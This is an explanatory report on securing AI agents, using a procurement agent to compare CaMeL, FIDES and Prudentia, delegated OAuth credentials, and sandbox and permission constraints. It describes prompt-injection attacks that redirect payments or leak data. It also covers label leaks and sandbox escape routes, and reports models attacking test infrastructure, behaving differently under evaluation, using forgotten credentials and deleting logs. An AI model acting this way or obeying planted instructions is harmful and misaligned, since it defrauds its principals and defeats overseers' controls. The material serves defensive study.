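The owner also has to choose which arguments need a trusted source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. That rule would block payment of every invoice the procurement agent receives, because the amounts arrive by email. A more workable policy would require the account number to come from the register and accept an emailed amount only if it matches a purchase order.

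Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees without adding more AI. He also repeated its designers' warning that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as confining the agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection cannot add calls to such a plan and can only make an answer wrong.

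A wrong figure can still cost money. If a registered supplier bills $4,900 for goods worth $490, the quarantined model will correctly extract $4,900. The label on that number records its source but doesn't show whether the amount is right.

Wrong answers can also change which of the plan's existing steps run. Suppose the program pays invoices marked urgent today and queues the rest for Friday's review. Anyone who writes "urgent" in an email can avoid the review. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, in which the attacker can't write a new branch but can choose the existing one that suits them best.

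There is a subtler problem with the labels themselves. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, adapt an example from the 1970s to show how a secret can escape from CaMeL without its label. In outline, the program is:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider", "rich!")
```

The balance is secret, so anything assigned under the first condition should become secret too. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The next line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the policy allows the email. If the balance is low, no email is sent. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL misses the leak because it updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to that variable, and here the leak comes from the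 skipped assignment to `rich`.

Only the privileged model writes programs, so an outsider can't submit this one, and the gap matters most if that model makes a mistake or pursues the wrong aim. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code surrounding the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether the policy blocked an attempt may itself depend on a secret. One attempt reveals one bit, but CaMeL doesn't track labels through the retry loop, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and proved its guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

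### FIDES lets the plan change

CaMeL's privileged model commits to a plan before the first tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose its next step after each result. The labels on the data then determine which steps it may still take.

Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists the permitted readers. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels:

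ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

The join always takes the more restrictive result. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. The reply to the rival paper company, which would combine the existing supplier's contract with the rival's email, gets this label:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing supplier's contract | Trusted | Procurement, legal, existing supplier |
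| Rival's email | Untrusted | Procurement, rival |
| Reply drafted from both | Untrusted | Procurement |

FIDES can apply two general policies. A tool call with real consequences, including its arguments, must come from trusted data. A call that sends data out may send it only to people on the data's list of readers. The reply violates both policies, and nobody had to foresee this combination of tools to write them. Costa and colleagues point out that the policy on readers limits what an injection can achieve but doesn't prevent one by itself.

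In a simple agent, these policies would be as restrictive as Willison and Bista's rule, because once the agent reads a single email, its whole context is untrusted and it can't pay anyone. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The model may read a variable if it has to, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

The planning model can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. To find out whether an email contains an invoice, for example, it needs only a yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email where it would refuse free text. An attacker can make the answer false but can't put an instruction in it. The owner still has to be careful about which questions to allow. If the question is whether the manager has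 approved a payment, a single false yes is enough to let a fraudulent payment through.

The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent contacts the rival only when the current price is above a certain level, the contact itself reveals information about the price. Costa and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any visible action once the agent had read something secret.

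Microsoft's Agent Framework now includes FIDES as a component that attaches both kinds of label to content and carries them through tool calls automatically, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing it with a basic agent that puts every result straight into the model's context. They ran both agents with and without policy checks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either.

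The checks, then, are what stop the attacks. The advantage of FIDES lies in how much work the agent can still do once they are on. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Task group | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
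| Chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers part of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where the policies allow many of the tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

The count of zero successful attacks calls for some caution because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company deploying an agent has no list of the attacks it will face. If it marks the supplier register as trusted and an attacker finds a way to edit the register, the policies won't block the fraud.

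CaMeL's results follow a similar pattern. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 cases the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and policy checks blocked most of the others. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Their own agent, built in their new language with checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

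Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They used no data policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The benefit varied widely between models. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested in a large competition.

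The two designs also differ in running costs, since developers pay for model use by the token. When Foerster and colleagues adapted both to agents that operate a computer screen, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planning model again at every step with the full history.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons unfairly favor the unprotected agent, because in practice a company would make it ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore count the AgentDojo tasks an agent completes without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask every time completed 24.3%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and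 policies so that the model can look for a way to comply with them. By this measure, labels let an agent do more by itself. The comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but not for one that would have let the agent run unsupervised.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves a lot of time when the email is genuine, but a manager who endorses the fraudulent supplier's email removes the untrusted label that would have blocked the payment.

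### Checking a whole plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's plan is a complete program, software can examine it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of every path it could take and passes the map to a model checker, a tool that tests whether a logical rule holds on all of them. A rule for the procurement agent might be:

AG(hold_invoice ⇒ AF(notify_manager))

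AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". So the rule requires that whenever the plan puts an invoice on hold, it later notifies a manager. Schneider's monitor can't enforce a rule of this kind, but CaMeLoT can check it because the remaining steps are already written down. The proof covers only the program, so the email server could still fail when the plan tries to notify the manager.

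If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of a path that does so, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. The agent has not made any tool calls yet, so it has nothing to undo.

In a mock security operations centre, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that its designers had built to break seven rules. A simplified version of CaMeL, which checked only where data came from, caught one. Most of the rules were chosen because CaMeL couldn't enforce them, so the result shows which kinds of rule CaMeLoT can express but gives little evidence of how often real plans go wrong. CaMeLoT also can't replace the checks made while the program runs. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools, and most of the rest depend on facts that aren't known at the planning stage, such as who will have access to a shared file.

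### Agents that instruct other agents

A company might divide the procurement agent's work among several agents, with one in charge. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked the lead agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. Neither that agent nor the lead agent changed its plan, because neither planning model read the records. The lead agent then put the summary in a message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to the attacker.

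The remedy is to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded in the multi-agent tests. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL had used this route.

### Agents that operate a computer screen

Some agents work by looking at a screen, moving the pointer and typing, instead of calling tools with names like "pay invoice". Planning their actions in advance seems impossible, since the agent can't know where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

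Foerster and colleagues got round this with much longer plans. At each stage, the program has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks the description against an expectation such as "a login page is open", and takes one of several prepared branches. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent kept 57% of the ordinary agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task, but 28% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts are hardly acceptable for tasks such as sending a payment, although they are for tasks such as changing a font.

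Branch steering is also a much greater danger when an agent works through a screen. Nearly every plan for a web task includes a routine for closing cookie notices. When the team disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker had chosen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some of these advertisements, and asking a second model to confirm the click didn't reliably help. A policy on labels is difficult to apply because a click is only a pair of coordinates, with no argument like "recipient" for a rule to test.

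Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on mock versions of GitLab and Reddit, using a text description of each page instead of a picture. They marked the site's own buttons as trusted and put all user-written text in variables hidden from the agent. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. The user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text.

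### When nobody can know the steps in advance

The main objection to fixed plans is that much useful work doesn't follow one. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that even ordinary faults, such as a missing software component, can break a plan written before the work started. An agent fixing a program can't list in advance the files it will need, because finding them is part of the job. They also argue that AgentDojo makes the problem hard to see, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy.

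The failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined support this. Most happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it had the data. In some, one agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned those for nearby dates, and the lead agent's program continued as if it had received the right ones. In procurement, a program could similarly ask for the March contract, receive the February one and pay the old price.

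Stronger models reduce the loss in task success but don't eliminate it. In industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better planner writes branches for more of the things that might go wrong. In their screen tests, Foerster and colleagues similarly found that many tasks that seemed to need constant observation were fairly predictable.

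But better planning can't help if the user wants the agent to take instructions from the data. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks most of them. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, since obeying text in an untrusted file is what an attacker wants the agent to do. The agent needs some trusted sign that it may follow the file's instructions, such as the user's endorsement or a record of who wrote the file.

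Xiang and colleagues would allow plans to change if a model approves each change. The approving model would receive only a short, structured description of the proposed change and none of the text that prompted it. This makes the model much harder to manipulate, but it still needs good judgement. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, a proposal to add the step "change bank details, supplier 2207" is plainly out of place. If the user asked it to sort out the supplier's account, the same proposal could be part of the task or an attempted fraud. Xiang and colleagues would refer such ambiguous cases to a person.

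The procurement agent rarely needs this flexibility. Invoices arrive in much the same way every time, so its owner can fix the steps for paying them and send anything unusual to the finance department. A coding agent has to choose its steps as it goes, so labels are more useful than a fixed plan. They can let the agent read a stranger's bug report and try out fixes, while stopping it from publishing the result until someone has reviewed it.

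## Agent identity, credentials and delegated authority

Each Cedar rule for the procurement agent names `Agent::"procurement"`, so it works only if the decision point can tell that agent apart from other programs and from the people it works for. Some rules also depend on who gave the agent its task. A junior clerk who may pay up to $1,000 shouldn't be able to pay $5,000 by asking the agent to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who is acting and for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

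### Three ways to log the agent in

Suppose the finance manager, who may pay invoices of up to $50,000 and edit supplier records, asks the agent to pay invoice 8841. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent the manager's login, but then the bank and the supplier register can't distinguish the agent from the manager. A $5,000 limit on the agent would also apply to the manager. The register can't block the agent from changing bank details while allowing the manager to. The approval rule also fails, because the agent can approve its own $12,000 payment in the manager's name.

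According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. When an agent uses those credentials, or runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account, the log attributes its actions to the person. If an agent pays an invoice this way using a manager's account, the log shows that the manager paid it, and if the manager denies it, nobody can prove otherwise. This matters most for financial transactions and health records, which need non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents whoever took an action from denying it later.

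A service account belongs to software rather than a person. If the procurement agent shares one with a travel-booking agent and a nightly invoice import, any $5,000 limit the bank sets on the account applies to all three. The finance department also can't suspend the agent without stopping the import. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that gives a procurement agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The evidence consists of chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which explains what happened on its own.

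The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and records who delegated the task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends keeping the agent's identity separate from those of the user, the model service and any other agent that started it. Two agents that use the same model can then have different limits.

| Arrangement | Limits on the agent | Rules about who asked | What a log entry proves |
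|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's login | Same as the manager's | Can't separate manager from agent | Someone used the manager's login |
| Shared service account | Same for all programs on the account | None | Someone or something used the account |
| Own identity and delegation record | The agent's own | Possible | The agent's credential made the payment under the manager's grant |

The agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance also want each agent to have its own identity.

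### A token that names both the user and the agent

OAuth already provides most of what the third arrangement needs. It is a standard in which an authorisation server issues access tokens. A token here is a signed record that a program presents with a request. The receiving service can check the signature, so it never needs the user's password.

When the manager asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent contacts the authorisation server. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, it presents its own credential together with the manager's token. The server can consult a field called `may_act`, which restricts who may act for whom. It then issues a new token with the manager and the agent in separate fields. This step is known as token exchange. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

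```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": "10:10",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "pay_invoice",
    "supplier": 2207,
    "invoice": 8841,
    "max_amount": 4800
  }]
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. The `aud` field names the service that should accept the token, so the contract database would reject it. The `exp` field gives the time the token expires. The last field uses an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. A traditional token carries only a broad label, such as "payments", which would cover every invoice. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists both this extension and token exchange among the parts of OAuth relevant to agents.

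The enforcement point checks the signature, the service and the time, then copies both names into its request to the decision point. The model writes none of these fields, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may still select the scope, and that cryptography only prevents later delegation from expanding it. If the procurement agent's model chose the scope after reading a fraudulent email, the fraudster could influence that choice. It would be safer for ordinary code to set the supplier and amount limits from the purchase order.

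### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent can start other agents and give them part of its work. *Agent-Native Applications* advises giving a sub-agent only the tools and data its task needs, instead of everything its parent can use. The parent shouldn't make the final decision about this access, since it may have been manipulated by an email.

Let E₀ be what the manager may do, G₁ the grant to the procurement agent and G₂ the grant to its sub-agent. The effective permissions of the two agents are:

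E₁ = E₀ ∩ G₁

E₂ = E₁ ∩ G₂ = E₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂

An intersection contains only what all its parts contain, so E₂ ⊆ E₁ ⊆ E₀, and authority cannot grow along the chain. In the table below, the procurement agent has started a sub-agent to settle the paper supplier's account, and a planted instruction has led the procurement agent to grant the sub-agent more authority than it has itself.

| | Manager | Grant to procurement agent | Grant to sub-agent | Effective permission of sub-agent |
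|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | Registered suppliers, up to $50,000 | Registered suppliers, up to $5,000 | Supplier 2207, up to $10,000 | Supplier 2207, up to $5,000 |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expiry | None | 17:00 | 18:00 | 17:00 |

The intersection takes the lowest amount limit and the earliest expiry, so the excessive grants have no effect. If the clerk with the $1,000 limit had started the run, the sub-agent could pay no more than $1,000. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, in which an employee uses an agent to exceed their own authority.

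Software can compute the intersection of grants only if it can compare them. Dollar amounts are easy to compare, but a grant to "sort out the supplier's account" is not. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, and that this ordering differs between fields. It also describes limiting the number of agents that delegation can pass through. With a limit of two, the procurement agent could start a sub-agent, but the sub-agent couldn't start another.

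The intersection of permissions doesn't limit totals, so sub-agents that inherit one daily limit need to share a counter attached to the original grant. It also doesn't control combinations of permitted actions, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, so those still require combination rules or data labels.

OAuth token exchange doesn't compute this intersection automatically. According to *Bounded Agents*, it can record the delegation chain by nesting one `act` field inside another, but it doesn't narrow the scope at each step. A company therefore has to program its authorisation server to refuse any sub-agent token with a broader scope than its parent's. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this is true only if the server doesn't fill in the nested `act` fields.

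*AIP* also objects that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent must contact the server each time it delegates. Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow the token itself. The issuer uses a secret key k and a keyed hash function, HMAC, to create a signature. Each new restriction then uses the previous signature as its key:

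s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier 2207 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 10:10")

The procurement agent gives its sub-agent the restrictions and s₂, but not the earlier signatures. The sub-agent can add a restriction by computing s₃. To remove the time limit it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The payment service, which knows k, recomputes the sequence and checks that the last signature matches. But any service that knows k could also create tokens, so macaroons suit a single organisation whose services trust one another.

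Either method depends on knowing who is in the chain. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it. If the procurement agent hands work to a vendor's agent that can't prove its identity, a valid token later in the chain doesn't restore verification.

### Short-lived credentials and brokers

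Many agents still use an API key, a fixed code that a service accepts from any program. NIST warns that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, usually gives broad access, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the key enters the context of an agent's model, an attacker can also inject an instruction telling the model to reveal it.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a thief copies the agent's token at 10:05 and it expires at 10:10, the thief can use it for at most five minutes, whereas a key that never expires works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. NIST also recommends tying a token to its sender with a protocol such as Demonstrated Proof of Possession. The agent's software keeps a private key and uses it to sign a proof for each request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

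Relying on expiry has the same weakness as caching an "allow", because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it after the finance department withdraws the grant. For payments, the decision point should also check that the grant is still active. Short-lived tokens can also expire before a slow task finishes. If a payment waits days for approval, the agent needs a new token, and the issuer can first check that the manager and the agent still have their authority.

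The agent also needs a way to prove its identity when it asks for its first token. Keeping a long-lived password in a configuration file would leave another secret to protect. SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, is an alternative. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists it with SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE and can check a program before issuing its identity.

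A credential broker goes further by keeping the secret from the agent altogether. When the model proposes to pay invoice 8841, the enforcement point first obtains a ruling. If the payment is allowed, the broker takes the bank's key from a protected store, attaches it to the approved request and sends the request to the bank. It then returns the result without the key. *AI Identity* calls such designs token vaults. In a response to NIST's concept paper, Project Navi LLC proposes three separate containers for the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out actions.

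The broker must attach the key only to the exact request the decision point approved. If it adds the key to anything the agent sends, a manipulated agent can make any payment the key allows, even without seeing the key. The broker must also set the destination itself, or the agent could make the broker send the key to a fraudster's server.

A broker can't protect a secret that a user types into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords, after which the agent could impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information.

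### Which standards are settled

A company can build much of this now. OAuth 2.0, SPIFFE and the common formats for tokens and certificates are established, and NIST says that organisations can already issue narrowly scoped credentials that only one service will accept. NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse in September. However, MCP uses OAuth 2.1 for authorisation, and that version was still a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote their paper.

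Standards for chains of agents are less mature. *AI Identity* reports that NIST's project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a gap that blocks business adoption. One emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry details of a grant through a series of calls and help ensure that authority narrows along the way. Another, WIMSE, extends program identities across multiple systems. For consumer agents, the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

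NIST's concept paper, published in February 2026, consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation, how to connect an agent's identity to a person's for approvals, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in its series on the subject. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments.

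The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Its first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That phase could therefore help the procurement agent's owner set up delegation within the company, but not decide how far to trust a supplier's agent that sends invoices.

### A valid identity doesn't establish intent

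Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the paper supplier, and the agent reads the fraudulent email with the new account number. The agent's token is genuine and unexpired, names the manager and the agent, and covers a $4,800 payment to supplier 2207. If the payment function accepts an account number, a request to pay the fraudster passes every identity check.

Narrow delegation limits the damage because the agent can't use this token to change the supplier's record, pay another supplier or send $48,000. But to stop the $4,800 payment, the decision point needs the rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register.

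Good identity records can make fraud harder to notice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and delay detection. Investigators need the log to show where the account number used for a payment came from, as well as who made the payment.

A grant may also fail to cover something the agent acquires during its work. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* considers authorised calls that return a new resource or identity outside the original grant. If a supplier's website returns a link that opens its whole account, permission to visit the website shouldn't automatically include permission to use the link.

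NIST adds that an agent with strictly limited authority may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more authority. If the procurement agent can read an old configuration file containing the bank's key, it can pay under another identity and bypass the limits in its own token.

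## What it takes for a constraint to hold against the agent

If the procurement agent pays with a forgotten bank key, it bypasses its $5,000 limit even though the limit is still in force. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends constraints "that agents cannot override", and a limit qualifies only if it meets several conditions. Anderson's panel set out two of them in 1972, when it required a checking mechanism that is tamper-proof and always invoked.

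### Five conditions

The check has to run outside the agent's process, for example in a gateway or in the payment service, where the agent can only send it requests.

The agent must also be unable to change the policy, its own privileges or the logs. An agent that can edit the file holding its limit can raise the limit to $50,000 and then comply with it. It could get the same result without changing the policy by giving itself the finance manager's role. If the system computes the daily spending total from the log, deleting entries also frees part of the allowance. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to isolate agents where they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. Its guidance describes a malicious insider who asks a patching agent with broad write access to install a security update and clean up the firewall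 logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The third condition is that the agent neither has nor can find a credential that gives it another way to reach the resource. A credential broker keeps the bank's key away from the agent, but copies of the key may remain in old files. The optional sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so the owner has to name each one.

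Denials must also override permissions, as forbid rules do in Cedar. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a narrow ban stays in force inside a broader area that the agent may read or write, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. In Claude Code's sandbox, however, the narrower of two overlapping read rules applies, so a permission can reopen part of a banned folder. This is convenient for developers, but an owner who relies on the broader ban has to make sure nobody can add such an exception. Anthropic's bans on credentials are stricter, because any settings file can add one and no other file can remove it.

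Finally, the action must not go ahead if the control fails. A control that fails to start can fail open or closed, just as a decision point can when it goes down. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Anthropic's default is to let the agent run commands without it, unless the owner has changed a setting. A company could install the agent on a new machine and turn on the sandbox, and the agent could still run every command outside it.

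### Grading six common constraints

The table applies the five conditions to six kinds of constraint, from weakest to strongest. The middle rows draw on Claude Code.

| Constraint | Runs outside the agent | Agent can't change it | No other route | Denials win | Failure stops the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | No | Usually | No | No | No |
| Trained refusal | No | Yes | No | No | No |
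| Deny list in a settings file the agent can write | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Administrator-managed settings | No | If it lacks administrator rights | No | Yes | If the administrator chooses |
| Sandbox | Yes | If it protects its own settings | For whatever it encloses | Mostly | If the owner chooses |
| Limit in the payment service | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that account | Yes | Yes |

A deny list in a settings file is firmer than a prompt because ordinary code applies it, but an agent that can write to the file can delete the list. Claude Code's sandbox therefore stops shell commands from writing to the files that hold the agent's settings. The only way Anthropic provides to exempt one of these files is to turn off file isolation entirely. However, the built-in file tools work outside the sandbox, and in a mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code writes to protected folders without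 asking for approval, including the folder that holds a project's settings. Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it. A formatting mistake can also remove a deny list, because Claude Code rejects a user's or project's entire settings file if it is malformed.

In Claude Code, settings that an administrator deploys take priority over the developer's own. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* notes that a developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit these settings, and that they apply only to Claude Code, so another program on the same machine can ignore them. An agent that runs with administrator rights can edit them too.

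Anthropic can also deliver these settings from its own servers. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged device can bypass the settings without administrator rights. If the first attempt to fetch the settings fails, Claude Code starts without them unless an administrator has configured it to exit. Claude Code treats an unreadable list of permitted tool servers as empty and admits none, but it ignores an invalid version requirement so that a faulty update can't lock every developer out.

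A limit in the payment service meets all five conditions, provided the agent has no login that can change the limit and no access to a second account. If the service crashes, no payments go through. The limit still covers only what the service can check.

### Why a trained limit is a tendency

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding refusals in many examples, which adjusts the model's weights until refusals become likely in similar situations. When the model runs, no component checks its output against the rule. The weights assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training has made the forbidden text improbable.

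Developers sometimes call their firmest trained limits "hard constraints". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses the term for things a model should never do, whatever its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate uses it for deny lists and safety policies in a programming interface, which software can enforce. A buyer who finds "hard constraints" in a vendor's description therefore needs to ask whether they are trained into the model or enforced by software.

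How often a trained model breaks a rule depends heavily on its surroundings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during hacking exercises. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, neither of which changes its weights.

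A reduction of that size is very valuable, but it doesn't set a ceiling. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If better instructions cut p from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 invoices is still about 63%. An attacker who keeps trying raises that chance further.

The probability is also hard to measure. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found its model retained instructions less reliably over long runs and changed the training to reduce the problem. So a short test could underestimate how often a long-running agent breaks a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, in which case even a long test could mislead.

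Enforced limits can fail too, because programmers make mistakes, but these failures differ in kind from failures of training. When the payment service compares an amount with 5,000, no wording in an email can affect the comparison, and a tester can check the amounts on either side of the limit. Once a programmer fixes a fault in that comparison, different wording from a supplier can't bring it back. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning loop because nobody can override them by manipulating the context. Training is still useful because it reduces how often the agent tests those limits.

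### Sandboxes from a process to a virtual machine

Sandboxes differ in how much they enclose and how much they share with the rest of the machine.

The lightest kind of sandbox encloses a single process and everything it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. The operating system blocks other writes while the command runs, so the limit holds even if a harmless-looking command does something unexpected. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar sandbox for Codex, which typically confines the agent to its current workspace.

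These sandboxes have deliberate exits. The sandboxes become firm limits on the agent only after someone closes these exits. A user can list commands that always run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also ask to retry it outside. In manual mode a person decides, but no one is asked if the mode skips prompts or an existing rule allows the command. Anthropic lets administrators turn these retries off. Codex has a full-access mode without file or network boundaries, which OpenAI says to use only when the agent should have full access.

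Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover the agent's other tools, so Anthropic also offers a runtime that puts the whole program inside the same kind of boundary. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes this runtime as a research preview. If the agent can write to the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration, it can still escape later by leaving a hook there that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. The runtime blocks the most dangerous of these writes, but on Linux it sets its list of protected files at launch, so the list doesn't cover a project that the agent creates afterwards.

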